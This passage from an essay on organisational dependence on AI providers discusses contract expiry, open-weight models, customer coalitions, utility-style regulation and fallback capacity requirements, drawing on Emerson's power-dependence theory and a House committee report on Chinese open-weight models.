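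Contracts that expire unless renewed give an organisation a regular chance to reconsider. Starting with Colorado in 1976, dozens of American states passed laws that would close state agencies unless legislators voted to keep them. Several states later repealed or suspended these laws, partly because the reviews took so much time. Organisations could likewise abandon expiry rules for AI contracts. By the fifth year, the benefits agency would have to renew its contract regardless of what the review found. Expiry would have more effect if the agency had to pass a switch-off drill before renewing, because managers would then have to maintain an alternative between reviews.

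### Open weights as a test case

If an organisation runs its own copy of an open-weight model, the provider cannot switch it off. This does not solve the problem of dependence, which involves more than who can switch the model off.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party give reasons to think it doesn't. Their joint report of 20 November examined American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

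The committees' chairmen compare the trend with the spread of Huawei and ZTE network equipment and of drones made by the Chinese company DJI. They write that removing those technologies takes years and costs billions of dollars once they are deeply embedded. Smalley reports this as a warning about the models too, but the chairmen say that replacing the models "can take months of work". The shorter estimate is easier to believe, since the Pentagon removed Claude in about seven months.

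The report's point about the difficulty of finding the models is stronger. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product, which another company then builds into its own. The last buyer may not know where the model came from. The Pentagon knew which supplier it wanted to remove, but a hospital might first have to ask every software vendor it uses which models are in its products. One of the report's 12 recommendations is an AI bill of materials, which would list the models in a product as a food label lists ingredients. Such a list would cost far less than replacing the models, but it would miss any that a vendor failed to declare.

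Owning a copy of a model also gives no right to the next version. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. It also cites researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". If access ended, a company could keep its old copy but would fall behind rivals with newer models.

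The chairmen want an American open-weight alternative, so they have a reason to emphasise the dangers of Chinese models. But much of what they describe would also apply to an American model. If the benefits agency ran its own copy of any open-weight model, the developer couldn't suddenly withdraw it, but the agency's fallback capacity would still be 10%.

### Bargaining together

Twenty agencies that each supply 2% of a provider's revenue have little influence separately, but if they negotiate as one customer, the provider risks losing 40%. Emerson distinguished forming a coalition from finding another supplier. A new supplier reduces the provider's power, while a coalition increases the customers' power by making them a single party. His examples include organised labour, in which workers who could not bargain individually did so together.

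A coalition of customers could demand longer notice before a provider withdraws a model, or insist on knowing which cloud the provider uses. Members give up some freedom, because they have to agree on what they want. The provider may break up the coalition by offering one member a special price, and competition law may forbid rival companies from negotiating together. The coalition also can't credibly threaten to leave if none of its members can manage without the service. And if it buys one model for everybody, its members will all make the same mistakes.

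Legislators can act on behalf of customers who are too scattered to organise. They could give large AI providers duties like those of a public utility, such as serving all customers on fair terms and giving long notice before ending a service. This would protect small organisations that a provider has no commercial reason to keep. But regulation strengthened Samuel Insull's electricity companies, and a utility licence could likewise make a dominant AI provider even harder to replace.

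A government could instead provide the service itself, perhaps by running an open-weight model on public computers. Agencies would share the cost, and voters would have some say over how the model behaves. But voters would then depend on the state, which already has power over them, and a minister who wanted to misuse the system would have one fewer company to persuade. Public provision is therefore safer as one option among several than as the only one.

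### Giving the provider something to lose

Emerson's remaining method is to make the stronger party value the relationship more. Groups often do this by giving prestige to members they fear losing, because prestige is easy to give and many people want it. A government could offer an AI provider a long contract or an official mark of approval, and withdraw it if the provider treated customers badly.

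This can make the relationship fairer without making it easier to leave. Emerson defined the cohesion of a relationship as the average of the two parties' dependence on each other. Suppose the agency's dependence on the provider is 5 and the provider's dependence on the agency is 1. The provider has an advantage of 4, and cohesion is 3. There are two ways to remove the advantage:

| | Agency's dependence | Provider's dependence | Provider's advantage | Cohesion |
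|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| **The provider comes to need the agency more** | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| **The agency comes to need the provider less** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both ways balance the relationship, but the first binds the two sides more tightly. The provider will hesitate to triple its price, but the agency still cannot decide its claims if the provider goes bankrupt. A contract worth enough to influence the provider may also give it more reason to lobby against alternatives. And providers don't always make concessions to keep revenue, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed.

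### Do careful organisations lose?

All of these remedies use resources, and an organisation that adopts them may lose to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to become uncompetitive, and companies that resist handing work to AI to eventually lose out to those that don't. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

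The objection is weakest against cheap remedies. An organisation that keeps its records in a common format, or spends 6% of its savings on keeping staff in practice, gives up little of what it gains from AI, and it may win customers when a rival's system fails. The objection is much stronger against keeping a full workforce in reserve.

The case for requiring a fallback is strongest when other people would bear most of the harm from an outage. Suppose a fallback costs a company 2% of its revenue each year. Without one, an outage every ten years would cost it 10% of a year's revenue, or an average of 1% a year, so the company does better without the fallback. But if each outage also costs its customers and their families twice as much as it costs the company, the average loss to everyone is 3% of the company's revenue a year, and the fallback would be worth having.

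A rule that applies to every competitor can remove this disadvantage. Banks, for instance, have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, so none can gain an advantage by operating with no protection against losses. A similar rule could require hospitals, payment companies and benefits agencies to maintain a minimum fallback capacity and prove it in drills. Customers or taxpayers would pay a little more. Ministries would also have to stop treating public agencies' spare staff as waste when setting budgets.

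Any organisation can make modest promises, sign shorter contracts and test a second model without waiting for such a rule. But organisations need common rules to make a reluctant provider hand over data or reveal which model its product uses. They also need help to preserve things no single organisation can sustain, such as a college course for caseworkers or a firm that supplies temporary ones.

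Timing makes such rules hard to pass. *The Digital Gorilla* cites research finding that AI regulation concentrates on later stages such as deployment and monitoring, when earlier design choices have already had effects that are hard to undo. A minimum set early would be easy to meet, because most staff would still have their skills, but legislators would have few failures to cite as justification.

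A minimum would also need regular revision. Sixty caseworkers can cover 30% of 100,000 claims. If the agency used AI to decide every claim again each month, they would cover only 2.5% of the 1.2 million decisions. Regulators would have to decide whether all the extra decisions needed a fallback, or only the essential ones. Under national rules, companies would still have to compete with foreign firms that had no such costs. Hospitals and benefits agencies face little foreign competition, so a government could start with them.
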